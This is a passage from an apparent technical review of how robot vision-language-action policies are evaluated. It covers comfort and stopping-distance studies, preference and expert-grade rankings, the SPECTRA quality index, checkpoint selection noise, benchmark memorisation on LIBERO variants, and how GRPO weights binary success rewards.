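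This approach weighs penalties against rewards but doesn't identify which changes anyone intended. If the robot could reach the eggs only by breaking the vase, it would do so, since the penalty for all three breakages would be $8 \times 0.875 = 7$ points, still less than the reward for the omelette. The result also depends on $\beta$, which a success rate doesn't help to set.

Evaluators can avoid some of this difficulty by specifying the intended change for each task. In Balaji and colleagues' pouring test, success requires at least 10 ml of water in the cup, and water on the laptop counts as damage. Their simulator also lets users decide what heat does to each object, so firewood can burn without penalty while a nearby toy can't. A list of permitted changes still isn't enough when order matters. Taping a box shut is part of packing it, but it is a mistake if the robot does it before putting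 anything inside.

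## Comfort and preferences of people

A robot can complete a task gently, on the first try, and leave every object where it belongs, yet still be unpleasant to sit beside. Suppose someone is eating at the table where the robot puts a bowl on a plate. The task would still count as a success if the arm swung past their face, lurched when a new command arrived, or paused for five seconds with the bowl in mid-air. It would also count if the motors whined or the person couldn't tell whether the arm was about to move towards them.

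Limits on contact force don't cover comfort or preferences either. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) point out in *CALM* that standards such as ISO/TS 15066 address physical hazards, but not the point at which a physically safe approach becomes unacceptable to the person.

### Questionnaires, predictions and stopping distances

Researchers in human–robot interaction often measure comfort by asking people. In *Visual Proactivity* (2026), participants walked to marked places in a room they shared with a robot. After four trials with each of three robot behaviours, they rated the robot's safety, predictability, naturalness and other qualities on seven-point scales. Some of the questions came from Godspeed, a standard questionnaire about people's impressions of robots.

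Such ratings measure perceived safety, which can change even if the physical risk stays the same. In the simulated rescue studied in *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), people felt safer when the robot behaved predictably and consistently. Participants who played the casualty felt less safe with repeated exposure, so people don't always get used to a robot.

Legibility is how easily an observer can tell from a robot's motion what it will do next. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), each participant watched ten clips of a mobile robot, each about ten seconds long. After each clip, they chose the robot's next move from six options, such as turning left or letting a pedestrian go first. They also rated their confidence in their answer and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7. Confident wrong answers are especially useful because they identify motion that misleads people. An evaluator could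 test an arm in the same way by pausing a video while the gripper approaches two cups and asking viewers which one it will take.

Gao and colleagues measured how close a robot could come before people felt uncomfortable. Forty-one participants sat in a chair, one at a time, while a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked towards them from 3.5 metres away at 0.4 metres per second. They pressed a button to stop it when it reached the limit of what they found comfortable. Each participant did this with four arm postures in each of two rooms.

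When the robot held its arms straight out, people stopped it 31 to 36 cm further away than when its arms hung down. Its outstretched hands reached 45 cm in front of its torso, so the extra distance offset most of the reach.

From these distances, Gao and colleagues estimated how close the robot could come before more than one person in five would stop it. If $D$ is a person's stopping distance and $c$ is the arm posture, this boundary is

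$$d_{80}(c) = \min\{\,d : P(D \le d \mid c) \ge 0.8\,\}$$

The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 metres. By this calculation, a robot with its arms straight out would exceed the one-in-five limit if it came closer than 1.10 metres. It could come closer without exceeding the limit if it stopped further away, lowered its arms and then continued.

Room size mainly affected people's comfort ratings and pupils, with no detectable effect on where they stopped the robot. People may therefore feel uncomfortable around a robot without intervening, and a count of interventions would miss their discomfort.

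These distances don't transfer directly to an arm working across a kitchen table. The robot held its arms still as it walked, and the participants came from a university community and were 25 years old on average. The time the robot took to stop also affected the distances. At 0.4 metres per second, a half-second delay would bring it 20 cm closer.

### VLAs around people

LIBERO, SIMPLER and RoboCasa-365 contain no people. LIBERO-Safety adds simulated hands, which can show whether the robot hit someone but not whether it made them uneasy.

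People are also missing from most training data. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded 164 hours of demonstrations in which a person and a two-armed robot shared a workspace. They trained versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on these recordings and other versions on the same tasks without a person present, then compared them in tests next to a person, with 20 trials per task. A trial failed if the robot touched the person or anything the person was holding, or if it acted out of turn.

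Both VLAs succeeded more often after training with people, especially when robot and person worked in parallel, and they collided less. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, demonstrators paused the arms when the person came near, and the trained policy often ran into the person. After Song and colleagues told the demonstrators to draw the arms back, the policy learned to move out of the way. The success check covers contact and coordination but not comfort, so an arm that stops a centimetre from someone's hand passes, as does one that stays half a metre away.

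A robot arm can move suddenly even when a VLA chooses sensible movements. Ogunwoye, Seyidov and colleagues (2026) explain in *JitterVLA* that VLAs send new target positions only a few times a second, and that computing and network delays make the targets arrive irregularly. An arm that heads straight for each new target can lurch. They replayed the same commands through different controllers in a simple simulation. For commands taken from recorded human reaches, with delays averaging 200 milliseconds, moving gradually between targets cut the 99th percentile of jerk by 83% but increased the arm's average deviation from the intended path from 9.9 to 11.9 cm.

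On a real arm, the same change reduced measured jerk by only 3% to 14%. Ogunwoye and colleagues state that they did not measure comfort or perceived safety.

A few recent studies have asked people about robots that handle objects. In *ExpressMM* (2026), observers watched a live demonstration of a mobile robot with an arm. They found the robot useful, but their ratings of comfort and safety were mostly neutral, and they had reservations about trusting it to hold objects safely.

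*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) compared two versions of a VLA on pushing and pouring tasks. Six people watched videos of both versions in 20 scenes per task, without knowing which was which. All six preferred the new version in most scenes. They agreed only moderately on individual scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 for pushing and 0.37 for pouring, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Because they watched recordings, their preferences don't reflect whether the arm would startle someone near it.

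There is almost no evidence on how comfortable people feel beside a robot run by a VLA, but there is much more on how they judge its work.

### Which policy evaluators prefer

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, collected preferences from people who were running the robots themselves. Seven academic institutions took part, all with the same type of arm on a movable table. Each comparison had four steps:

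1. A central server picked two policies at random and gave the evaluator only their network addresses.
2. The evaluator arranged a scene and wrote an instruction of their choice.
3. They ran both policies, one after the other, from closely matched starting positions.
4. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the one they preferred and explained why.

Evaluators decided for themselves what made one policy better than another. They made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. For each task, they also ran the other five policies and scored their progress, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. Atreya and colleagues averaged the progress scores to produce a reference ranking.

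To turn preferences into a ranking, one can use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If A's ability is 1 higher than B's, A should win 73% of the time. The fitted abilities are those that make the recorded preferences most likely.

This model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, but RoboArena's evaluators chose tasks of very different difficulty. Atreya and colleagues therefore assumed a number of hidden task types. Type $t$ makes up a share $\nu_t$ of the comparisons and has difficulty $\tau_t$, and each policy has an offset $\psi$ for being unusually good or bad at it. The chance that policy A solves a task of that type is $q_{A,t} = \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)$, and A wins if it solves the task and B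 doesn't:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\, q_{A,t}\,(1 - q_{B,t})$$

Suppose policy A has ability 1, policy B has ability 0 and the offsets are zero. On a task of difficulty 0, A succeeds 73% of the time and B 50%, so A wins 37% of comparisons and B wins 13%. On an easy task of difficulty −3, A succeeds 98% of the time and B 95%, so A wins only 5% of comparisons and B wins 2%. Most comparisons on easy tasks therefore provide little information about which policy is better.

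The fitting procedure needs only the preferences. It estimates which type each comparison probably belonged to, adjusts the abilities and difficulties to match, and repeats both steps until the abilities stop changing.

The preference-based ranking matched the reference better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. But because the reference consists of progress scores, the test shows only that preferences can identify the policies that get furthest. It doesn't show that preferences measure execution quality.

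Better evidence for that comes from the 11% of comparisons in which preferences and progress scores disagreed, often because both policies had the same score. Atreya and colleagues published seven examples with the evaluators' reasons. One evaluator preferred a robot that finished on the first try to one that dropped the object and had to pick it up again. Another disliked sluggish movements. A third preferred decisive motion to a robot that succeeded "by chance after multiple attempts". Others objected to a robot that turned aside to some plastic food on its way to a drawer, and to one that kept grabbing a cup after putting it down.

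Most of these reasons concern retries, speed and hesitation. None of the seven mentions noise, closeness or unease. These are illustrative examples, so they don't show how often evaluators had each reason.

The evaluators were also researchers, including many of the paper's authors. They are used to robot arms and want to know how well a policy works, so a quick, confident movement may impress them more than it would someone eating beside the arm. To protect its robots, RoboArena has a specially trained evaluator try each new policy first, ready to intervene, so the most alarming policies should never reach the other evaluators. Yet the strongest policy in the study, π0-FAST-DROID, moved when an evaluator told it to do nothing, which a household user might find more worrying than slowness.

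### Expert grades and written rules

Pairwise preferences show which rollout was better but not by how much. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had ten experts grade videos of real robots from 1 to 10, considering success, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. The experts didn't know which robots were under human control and which ran learned policies.

The table shows how closely the ranking by each score matched the ranking by the experts' average grades. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

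| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.53 |
| Physical measures, weighted by hand | 0.78 |
| The same measures, weighted to match expert rankings | 0.90 |
| One expert compared with the others | 0.91 |

The correlation for success is low partly because a score of 0 or 1 can't distinguish one success from another. The experts must also have graded a fair number of failures above successes, perhaps because a careful attempt that narrowly missed looked better than a clumsy one that worked. About 37% of the graded rollouts were failures. If the test set had a similar share, placing every success above every failure would still have given a correlation of about 0.84.

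The high correlations for the physical measures are less surprising, because the measures cover the same four criteria that the experts used.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model, AutoEval, to predict the grades, and used it to compare five policies over 100 rollouts each. RDT succeeded in 56% of its rollouts and ACT in 40%, but ACT's average predicted grade was higher, at 3.70 compared with 2.43 for RDT. This suggests that experts would prefer ACT even though it fails more often, but nobody graded the rollouts by hand.

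Another option is to write down what good execution means for each task. In *Beyond Success*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this for eight LIBERO tasks in a benchmark called LIBERO-Elegant. The rules include holding a ketchup bottle until it is fully inside the basket, centring a bowl on its plate, inserting a book straight and leaving neighbouring objects where they are. A rollout is an "elegant success" if the robot completes the task and follows its rule. Over 50 rollouts per task, π0.5 achieved this 44.2% of the time and the smaller SmolVLA 49.8%.

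The demonstrations were no better. All 327 completed the task, but annotators judged only 148 of them (45%) to be of high quality.

Mao and colleagues improved the results without retraining the policies. They trained a second network, a critic, to rate possible movements. When the critic's rating suddenly changed, the policy generated several movements and the robot carried out the highest-rated one. This raised SmolVLA's rate of elegant successes to 67.2%. On six tasks with a real arm, the rate rose from 34.3% to 58.0%.

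The rules for success reflect the researchers' own idea of good work and cover only what happens to objects. Many people would accept a bowl placed slightly off centre but object to having the robot's elbow in their face.

### Learning tolerances from demonstrations

Writing rules for every task takes a lot of work. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) instead derive the rules from demonstrations, using a method called SPECTRA. For each task, a scripted program produces 30 successful demonstrations in a simulator. SPECTRA divides each demonstration into stages, such as grasping and inserting, and each stage into ten steps of progress, so that fast and slow demonstrations line up. At each step, it compares the positions and angles of the objects relative to one another, the gripper and the table.

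SPECTRA assumes that the demonstrations agree closely wherever precision matters. Each pair of objects can vary in six independent directions, which combine shifts and rotations. SPECTRA treats a direction as constrained if the standard deviation across the demonstrations is below 4 mm. For example, a peg's sideways position is constrained near the hole, while a ball's rotation is never constrained.

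To score a new rollout, SPECTRA measures how far it deviates from the average demonstration in each constrained direction and divides by the standard deviation, giving $z_i(t)$ for direction $i$ at time $t$. It sets a tolerance $z_0$ that covers 95% of the demonstrations' own deviations. Apart from a special rule for directions in which the demonstrations agree to within 3 mm, the cost at each moment is the average excess over the $n(t)$ constrained directions:

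$$c(t) = \frac{1}{n(t)}\sum_i \max\big(0,\ |z_i(t)| - z_0\big)$$

If $\bar{c}$ is the average cost over the rollout, the quality index is

$$Q = \gamma\, e^{-\bar{c}/2}$$

where $\gamma$ is 1 if the objects end in the right positions and 0 otherwise.

Suppose only the peg's sideways position is constrained, with a standard deviation of 3.5 mm and a tolerance of $z_0 = 2$. The cost is zero when the peg is up to 7 mm off. At 14 mm, $z = 4$ and the cost is 2. If the peg stays there for half the rollout and within tolerance for the rest, $\bar{c} = 1$ and $Q = 0.61$.

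Genua and colleagues tested whether $Q$ agrees with people. They took 105 simulated rollouts by Diffusion Policy, ACT and π0.5 on seven tasks, of which 81 were successes. Fifteen people rated each from 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect) without knowing which policy had produced it. These are the rank correlations with the average ratings:

| Measure | All rollouts | Successes only |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA's $Q$ | 0.81 | 0.61 |
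| PRM-as-a-Judge's quality score | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, as judge | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Shorter path | – | 0.42 |
| Lower jerk | – | 0.33 |

The drop from 0.81 to 0.61 shows that part of the agreement came from separating failures from successes, which an ordinary success check also does. Differences among successes are smaller and harder to judge. The raters also agreed less with one another, with the reliability of a single rater falling from 0.82 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

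Disagreement among raters explains little of the drop, however, because the average of all fifteen raters' scores remained reliable, at 0.95. There must be something that people saw and $Q$ does not measure. In the drawer-closing task, $Q$ correlated only 0.22 with the ratings of successful rollouts, compared with 0.54 for low jerk, which suggests that people were judging smoothness. In the peg-insertion task, the better-rated successes tended to have longer paths and more jerk, and the correlation for $Q$ was higher, at 0.44. Each task had only 8 to 14 successes, so these figures are rough.

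The choice of measure also changes which policy looks best. Diffusion Policy ranks first and ACT last on $Q$, but ACT ranks first on both path length and jerk.

On a real arm, scoring demonstrations with $Q$ revealed errors that people had missed. All 360 hand-controlled demonstrations looked successful, but 13 scored 0 because the object was slightly out of place. Policies trained on the 100 best-scoring demonstrations for each of two tasks succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 for policies trained on random selections. Each policy was trained only once, so this is an early result.

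Because $Q$ measures resemblance to the demonstrations, a good method that none of them used will score badly. But people can also use the demonstrations to teach it their preferences. Genua and colleagues note that if a can's label faced the user in every demonstration, SPECTRA would learn that orientation. It would not learn how much room to leave the user, because it tracks only the gripper and the objects.

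## Choosing policies by success rate

Researchers can measure how gently, quickly or considerately a robot works, but they mostly choose between policies by success rate. During training, a team saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, and often keeps the one that succeeds most. Authors and reviewers then decide whether to publish the result, and other groups decide which published model to build on. These choices don't change how any single policy moves, but they can change how robots behave if the policies people keep differ from those they discard.

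### Indifference and adverse selection

Success rate could be unrelated to execution quality, so that a policy that shoves bottles aside is as likely to be chosen as one that doesn't. Choosing by success rate could also result in adverse selection, where the chosen policies are rougher than the rejected ones. This is a much stronger claim.

The correlation $r$ between success rate and execution quality tells them apart. Suppose both vary roughly normally across $k$ candidates. Picking the candidate with the highest success rate then changes the expected quality by

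$$\Delta Q = r\,\sigma_Q\,m_k$$

where $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of quality and $m_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ standard normal draws, about 1.54 for ten candidates. If $r$ is zero, the winner is of average quality. If $r$ is negative, selection makes execution worse, and if $r$ is positive, selection improves it, though less than choosing by quality directly would.

Evidence for indifference has to come from policies running the same tasks, because a hard task lowers success and causes more contact for any policy. Under indifference, successes would be about equally clean at every success rate, whereas under adverse selection they would get rougher as the rate rises. The best test would compare successes from the most successful checkpoint of a training run with those from many other checkpoints of the same run. SafeVLA-Bench includes only one checkpoint of each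 policy, so it can only be used to compare published models.

### Success and safety rankings

Fan and colleagues ranked policies by success rate and by safety rate, the share of all rollouts, failures included, that break no rule. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. If the more successful policy is also the safer one in $C$ pairs and the less safe one in $D$ pairs, then, leaving ties aside,

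$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The rank correlation $\tau$ between success and safety is 0.53 across all suites, but much of that reflects RoboCasa-365's kitchens, which lower both rates for every policy. Within a suite, $\tau$ is 0.34, which means the more successful policy was safer in about two thirds of pairs. The most successful policy was also the safest in two of the five suites.

A $\tau$ of 0.34 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.5 if the rates are normally distributed. Choosing the most successful of ten policies would then give roughly half the gain in safety rate that choosing the safest would. Choosing by success rate therefore tends to favor safer policies, but it is weak guidance, and the relation was statistically significant in only two suites.

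Part of the relation is automatic, because failures break rules more often than successes do. Dividing each policy's SBU by its success rate removes this effect by giving the share of successes that were unsafe. Among the fifteen LIBERO policies with success rates above 90%, this share averaged 17.8% for the five most successful and 21.6% for the five least successful. The more successful policies therefore had slightly safer successes, which is the opposite of adverse selection.

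OpenVLA-7B, one of the three weakest policies, succeeded in only 69.4% of rollouts, yet just 15.6% of its successes were unsafe, the lowest share of all eighteen policies. It may have succeeded mostly on easy tasks, where there is less to hit.

Success rates don't distinguish safe successes from unsafe ones, which does the most harm when two policies are nearly tied. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of LIBERO rollouts and another VLA, InternVLA-M1, in 96.4%, but their safe success rates were 75.2% and 79.6%, respectively. A team that chose π0.5 for its 0.2-point lead would give up 4.4 points of safe success.

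For some tasks, choosing policies by success rate probably does favour good execution. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain et al., 2026) reports about 1,700 real trials in which 281 policies plugged in a network cable with a five-fingered hand. Among 21 checkpoints of one type of policy, those that predicted shorter, smoother paths on recorded data inserted the plug more often. The correlations of path length and roughness with success were between −0.70 and −0.80. Policies with jittery predictions hovered and misaligned the plug at the socket. But Abbas and colleagues tried 67 measures, and only five closely related ones held up for that type of policy.

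Evidence in the other direction is weaker. In the FAVLA experiments on gear assembly and box flipping, two components raised both success and peak force, but the increases could be due to chance.

### More safe successes and more unsafe ones

Fan and colleagues ran five of their kitchen policies from the same starting states. Their published rates are enough to divide each policy's rollouts into four outcomes, shown here in percent:

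| Policy | Success rate | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1 | 23.1 | 20.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 53.6 | 29.0 | 24.6 | 22.0 | 24.4 |
| PRTS | 64.1 | 33.7 | 30.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3 | 37.2 | 31.1 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9 | 44.2 | 37.7 | 5.9 | 12.2 |

The safety rate, which adds safe successes to safe failures, stays between 48.9% and 52.0% because safe failures, in which the robot neither finishes the task nor breaks a rule, almost disappear as success rises. Although Fan and colleagues conclude that higher success does not improve safety, the safe success rate nearly doubles from the weakest policy to the strongest. Of the 38.8 extra percentage points of success, 21.1 are safe and 17.7 are unsafe.

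Whether this counts as progress depends on whether the robot's owner cares about safety per rollout or per completed task. With either policy, about half of rollouts break a rule, but the stronger policy has far fewer unsafe rollouts per completed task. If the robot repeated each task until it succeeded, 100 completed tasks would involve about 111 unsafe rollouts with GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 and 61 with Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

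For all five policies, between 45.5% and 47.5% of successes were unsafe. This is close to what we would expect if a policy's success rate were unrelated to how safe its successes were. Policies with higher scores succeeded more often, but their successes were about as likely to be unsafe.

Choosing by success rate can still be a mistake in individual cases. Among the four kitchen policies tested from a different set of starting states, GR00T N1.5 succeeded more often than π0.5 (47.2% against 42.3%) but had a lower safe success rate (20.9% against 22.5%). The 1.6-point difference in safe success could be due to chance, but a leaderboard of success rates would have shown only GR00T N1.5's 4.9-point lead.

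### Picking the luckiest checkpoint

A measured success rate varies by chance. If a policy's true success rate is $p$, the standard error over $n$ independent rollouts is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true success rate of $p = 0.8$ and $n = 50$ trials, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. Suppose a team tests ten checkpoints that all have this success rate and reports the best result. By the normal approximation, that result will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or nearly 9 points, above the true rate. The exact binomial figure is slightly over 8 points. If the team then compares this result with a single test of an equally good rival policy, it will probably report a false improvement.

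More rollouts reduce the error but don't remove the problem, because the differences between leading policies are also getting smaller. At a true success rate of 98%, 2,000 rollouts give a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and the best of ten equally good checkpoints scores on average about half a point above its true rate. The four most successful LIBERO policies in SafeVLA-Bench are within 0.3 points of one another. With 800 rollouts each, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

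Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GenPA*, describe their selection openly enough to show the effect. They turned an image generator into a robot policy, tested ten checkpoints on LIBERO's 2,000 standard rollouts and kept the one with the most successes. They then tested it on LIBERO-Plus, the altered version of the benchmark, and did the same with the last checkpoint. These are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

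| What the network learned to predict | LIBERO, best of ten | LIBERO, last | LIBERO-Plus, best of ten | LIBERO-Plus, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 98.80 | 98.28 | 79.49 | 79.45 |
| Actions and current depth | 98.87 | 98.53 | 82.33 | 82.35 |
| Actions and future images | 98.68 | 98.18 | 81.80 | 82.15 |

The selected checkpoints lead by 0.3 to 0.5 points on LIBERO, about the lead that chance alone would give the best of ten equally good checkpoints, and they have no lead on LIBERO-Plus. LIBERO scores also barely reflected the benefit of learning to predict depth, which raised the LIBERO-Plus score by almost 3 points but the selected checkpoint's LIBERO score by only 0.07.

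Sometimes the checkpoints really do differ. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on each LIBERO suite. The best checkpoints averaged 97.6% success and the last ones 95.1%. On LIBERO-Long the gap was 4.4 points, which is probably too large for luck alone. Jiang and colleagues point out that LIBERO has no separate validation set, so anyone who picks a checkpoint by its score is picking it on the test itself.

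The resulting inflation seems to be small for well-known models. When Jiang and colleagues redrew LIBERO's starting states and ran three published policies 10,000 times each, every success rate changed by less than one point. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) reran seven released models. Excluding SmolVLA, whose released version had much less training than the published one, the models scored within 1.9 points of their published results, four below and two above. An error of that size doesn't matter for judging whether a policy works at all, but it is larger than most gaps at the top of the leaderboard.

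Training adds further noise, because the same recipe with a different random seed produces a different policy. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds was 1.5 points on LIBERO for the VLA π0 and 3.9 points on SIMPLER. If a paper reports only one training run per method, readers can't tell whether a higher success rate came from a better method or a lucky seed.

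Success checks can also be wrong in ways that favour some policies over others, and running more rollouts would not fix this. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) rescored the same rollouts with corrected checks. Success rates fell on RoboCasa-365 and rose on RoboDojo, and the share of changed verdicts varied by policy.

Jiang and colleagues also checked how many claims of a new best result would pass a significance test at the 5% level. Because papers usually publish only averages, the researchers counted a claim as passing only if every set of rollout results consistent with those averages would pass. By this standard, 19.8% of the claims passed on LIBERO, 19.7% on SIMPLER, 53.3% on an older version of RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The other claims may be true, but the published averages aren't enough to establish them.

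### Memorised movements

A policy can also achieve a high success rate by repeating movements from its training data. LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they train on, with the objects moved barely noticeably. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had all exceeded 90% on the standard test, but success fell to 0% under some of the changes.

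The recordings suggest why. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. The arm moved in nearly the same way when the instruction was replaced with random letters. On LIBERO-Goal with the objects in new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of rollouts, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

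Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found a similar pattern with seven kinds of change. Moving the camera cut the success rate of one VLA, UniVLA, from 95.2% to 4.3%. Rewording the instruction lowered success rates much less. To test whether this reflected good understanding of language, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, no instruction at all, and its success rate on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

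Jiang and colleagues tested a network that receives a task number instead of a written instruction. It has 90 million parameters, compared with several billion in many VLAs, yet it came within one point of the best published result on three of the four suites in LIBERO, the standard test. A high LIBERO score therefore doesn't demonstrate real understanding, though it doesn't rule it out.

Jiang and colleagues object that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus present situations outside the training data, so a drop may reflect a policy's limits in new situations more than a tendency to overfit the test. In a narrower check on CALVIN, they placed the blocks at new positions within the range seen in training. X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14 tasks completed in a row, out of five. This was a 25% drop, compared with 21% and 23% for two older policies. X-VLA still came first, so although the original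 scores overstated how well all three policies performed, choosing by those scores would have picked the best one.

Errors in the altered benchmarks also account for some of the reported failures. Deng and colleagues found that most LIBERO-Plus instructions ended in stray text describing the alteration, such as camera settings, and removed it before testing. On LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks, the score depends on which version of the instruction the policy receives. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) report in *RageVLA* that π0.5 averages 1% on the public leaderboard but 26% in an independent evaluation that used the instruction for the new task. A score near zero therefore understates π0.5's performance on these tasks, although 26% is still a steep drop from its score on the original ones.

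#### Which newer policies hold up

Deng and colleagues tested seven policies on LIBERO-Plus with the cleaned instructions. The LIBERO scores are the developers' own.

| Policy | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GenPA | 99.1 | 83.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 85.6 |
| ImageWAM | 98.4 | 82.1 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 70.2 |
| VLANeXt | 97.4 | 83.6 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 85.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 71.8 |

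Five of the seven policies stay above 80% on LIBERO-Plus, far better than most of the models that Fei and colleagues tested a year earlier. But it is hard to tell from the LIBERO scores which five. The policy with the higher LIBERO score also did better on LIBERO-Plus in 12 of the 21 possible pairs, only slightly more than the 10.5 expected by chance. π0.5, for example, is second from last on LIBERO but first on LIBERO-Plus.

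Choosing between older policies by their LIBERO success rates can favor one that does much worse on LIBERO-Plus. UniVLA beat π0-FAST on LIBERO by 95.2% to 85.5%, but π0-FAST leads by 61.6% to 42.9% in the figures that Yin and colleagues compiled for LIBERO-Plus.

In one experiment, the less robust policy had the higher standard score. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared a policy trained with one fixed camera position to one trained with a mixture of positions. The first scored 91.1% on standard LIBERO and the second 78.7%. With the camera moved, the first fell to 16.8% and the second reached 74.7%. A team choosing between the two by LIBERO score would have kept the policy that mostly fails when the camera moves. This is adverse selection against robustness rather than against gentle execution. The study's own method, which trains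 on the same moments rendered from several viewpoints, avoided the problem because it scored highest on both tests, with 94.2% on standard LIBERO and 87.2% with the camera moved.

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 98.2% on standard LIBERO, 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose and 91.2% with reworded instructions, but large changes of viewpoint or layout still cause problems. Policies trained only on the standard demonstrations do even worse when objects swap positions. The policy in *Let It Be Simple* (2026) succeeded in 75.5% of LIBERO-PRO rollouts with altered objects and 82.6% with reworded instructions, but in only 16.2% with changed tasks and 2.6% with swapped positions.

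Such averages can still hide memorisation. OpenVLA averages 52% on LIBERO-PRO even though it solves none of the tests with new positions or tasks, because a memorised movement still works when only the colour of a bowl or the wording of the instruction changes. π0.5 has almost the same average, 53%.

Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 training rollouts with objects and furniture moved and turned at random. Their policy, RageVLA, had a success rate of 72% overall and 55% on new positions and tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5 on the leaderboard. When they fed it false object positions but correct camera images, its success on LIBERO-Object fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy evidently acts on the positions it is given. RageVLA has only 0.21 billion parameters, which suggests that varied demonstrations mattered more than size.

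### Which papers appear and which models spread

There is little direct evidence of how benchmarks steer robotics research. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026. They write that authors choose their benchmarks and tune their methods until they can claim the best result on each, but they do not count how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues state that LIBERO shapes research directions, but they do not measure this influence either. Measuring it would take records of rejected papers and abandoned projects, or interviews with the reviewers and team leaders who made the decisions.

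There are indirect signs that researchers feel pressure to report weak benchmarks. *APT* (2026) reports 96.1% on LIBERO while explaining that the benchmark mainly tests familiar situations and that the result isn't meant to show superiority. Readers were apparently expected to want the number anyway. Jiang and colleagues suggest that researchers use the audit to argue against having to report a weak benchmark, so they probably believe that such pressure exists.

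The best-of-ten problem also arises on a larger scale when many teams compete. If 79 teams each ran 2,000 rollouts of a policy with a true success rate of 97.5%, the luckiest would score about 98.3%. Readers who saw only the top score would credit that team's method with an improvement of nearly a percentage point.

A team that wants a model to build on also can't choose one by success rate alone. For SIMPLER, Jiang and colleagues trained four tiny policies, one per task, on simulated demonstrations recorded right beside the test positions. The four policies together succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts, and X-VLA, a general model about forty times the size of each, succeeded in 92. The scores are almost the same, but only X-VLA would be a sensible starting point for new tasks.

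In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose judging models on capability, the cost of training and running them, how well others can reproduce the results, and what the experiments establish about the method. They note that two checkpoints with similar success rates can need very different amounts of computing power, and that a strong published checkpoint can come with a training recipe that works poorly elsewhere. But they still measure capability by success rate, so a team could follow their whole procedure without learning how hard the arm presses.

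## Training policies on a success signal

Choosing a checkpoint by its success rate does not change the checkpoint, but reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning compares individual rollouts and updates the policy after each comparison. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, how the robot succeeds matters for training almost only insofar as it changes the chance of success.

### From a group of rollouts to a training signal

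Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the weighting described earlier: the weight $A_i$ of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the group succeeds and every reward is 0 or 1, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weights then depend only on $p$:

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

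If six out of eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets $0.25/0.433 = +0.58$ and each failure gets $-0.75/0.433 = -1.73$.

If the robot shoved a bottle aside in two of the six successes and reached around it in the other four, all six get +0.58, and training reinforces the shove along with the other actions in those rollouts. It also reinforces a missed grasp if a later grasp in the same rollout succeeds.

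| Successes out of 8 | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

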